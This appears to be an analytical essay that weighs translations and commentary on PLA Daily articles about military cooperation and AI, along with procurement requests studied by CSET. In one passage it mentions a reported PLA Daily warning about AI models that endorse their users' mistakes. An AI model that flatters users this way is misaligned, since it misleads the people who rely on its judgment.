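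Readers can check Pardhi's translations against the Chinese text in China Tech Dispatch. She also compares Jiang's version with the *Zuo Zhuan*, the ancient chronicle that records the battle. She notices that Jiang, unlike the chronicle, places infantry on both sides of each chariot as well as behind it. She says her sketches of the formation, made with AI tools, are interpretations, and she asks readers for corrections.

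Pardhi's most persuasive observation is that Jiang presents cooperation between military branches as a Chinese tradition rather than a Western import. That could make officers more willing to accept reform.

Some of her other conclusions go beyond what the article supports. Jiang uses Clausewitz's idea that war is a continuation of politics but doesn't name him, and Pardhi infers from this that the PLA has "completely absorbed" modern foreign military theory. She also says the PLA accepts Clausewitz case by case, which is hard to reconcile with "completely". Mao quoted the same idea in *On Protracted War* in 1938, so Jiang could have taken it from the party's own canon.

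She also suggests that "fish-trap" might be a better reading than "fish-scale", because the formation let the enemy's centre push in and then held it there. This only partly fits the *Zuo Zhuan*, in which the duke's army first routed the king's allies on the wings and then closed in on the centre.

Jiang's article provides little evidence about technology because it discusses no particular AI system, exercise or purchase. It may show that PLA officers still need persuading to work together, though armies also repeat such advice out of habit.

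### What PLA Daily can prove

PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so it is a good guide to the ideas that the leadership is willing to put before its officers. According to ChinaTalk, few members of the Chinese public read PLA publications, but the armed forces use them for training and education. Still, a lecturer's article is a proposal, and it does not show that the PLA has adopted the idea, let alone that it has a working weapon.

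PLA Daily also publishes conflicting views. In April 2026, it urged the PLA to integrate AI faster and called the US-Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare (Liu, 2026). But Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* describes another PLA Daily article about models that endorse their users' mistakes. Anyone who read only one of these articles would get the wrong impression of the debate. Takagi reduces this problem by reading a whole year of articles. Pardhi selects individual articles, which is better for understanding an argument than for judging how common it is.

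Procurement requests are stronger evidence because they show what the PLA is trying to buy. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting.

But Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the requests led to working systems that the PLA adopted. They had no classified documents and left most requests for drones to later studies. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents, so outsiders cannot easily check their findings.

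Pardhi's newsletter covered cognitive warfare, control of networks and protection against quantum computers in 2022, and the PLA later made related requests for deepfake systems, network defences and tests of quantum-resistant encryption. But none of her twelve titles from 2022 and 2023 mentions submarines or satellites, which both feature heavily in the CSET study. PLA Daily discussed deep-sea combat by unmanned weapons in 2023, so the omission probably reflects Pardhi's choice of topics more than a lack of Chinese writing on the subject.
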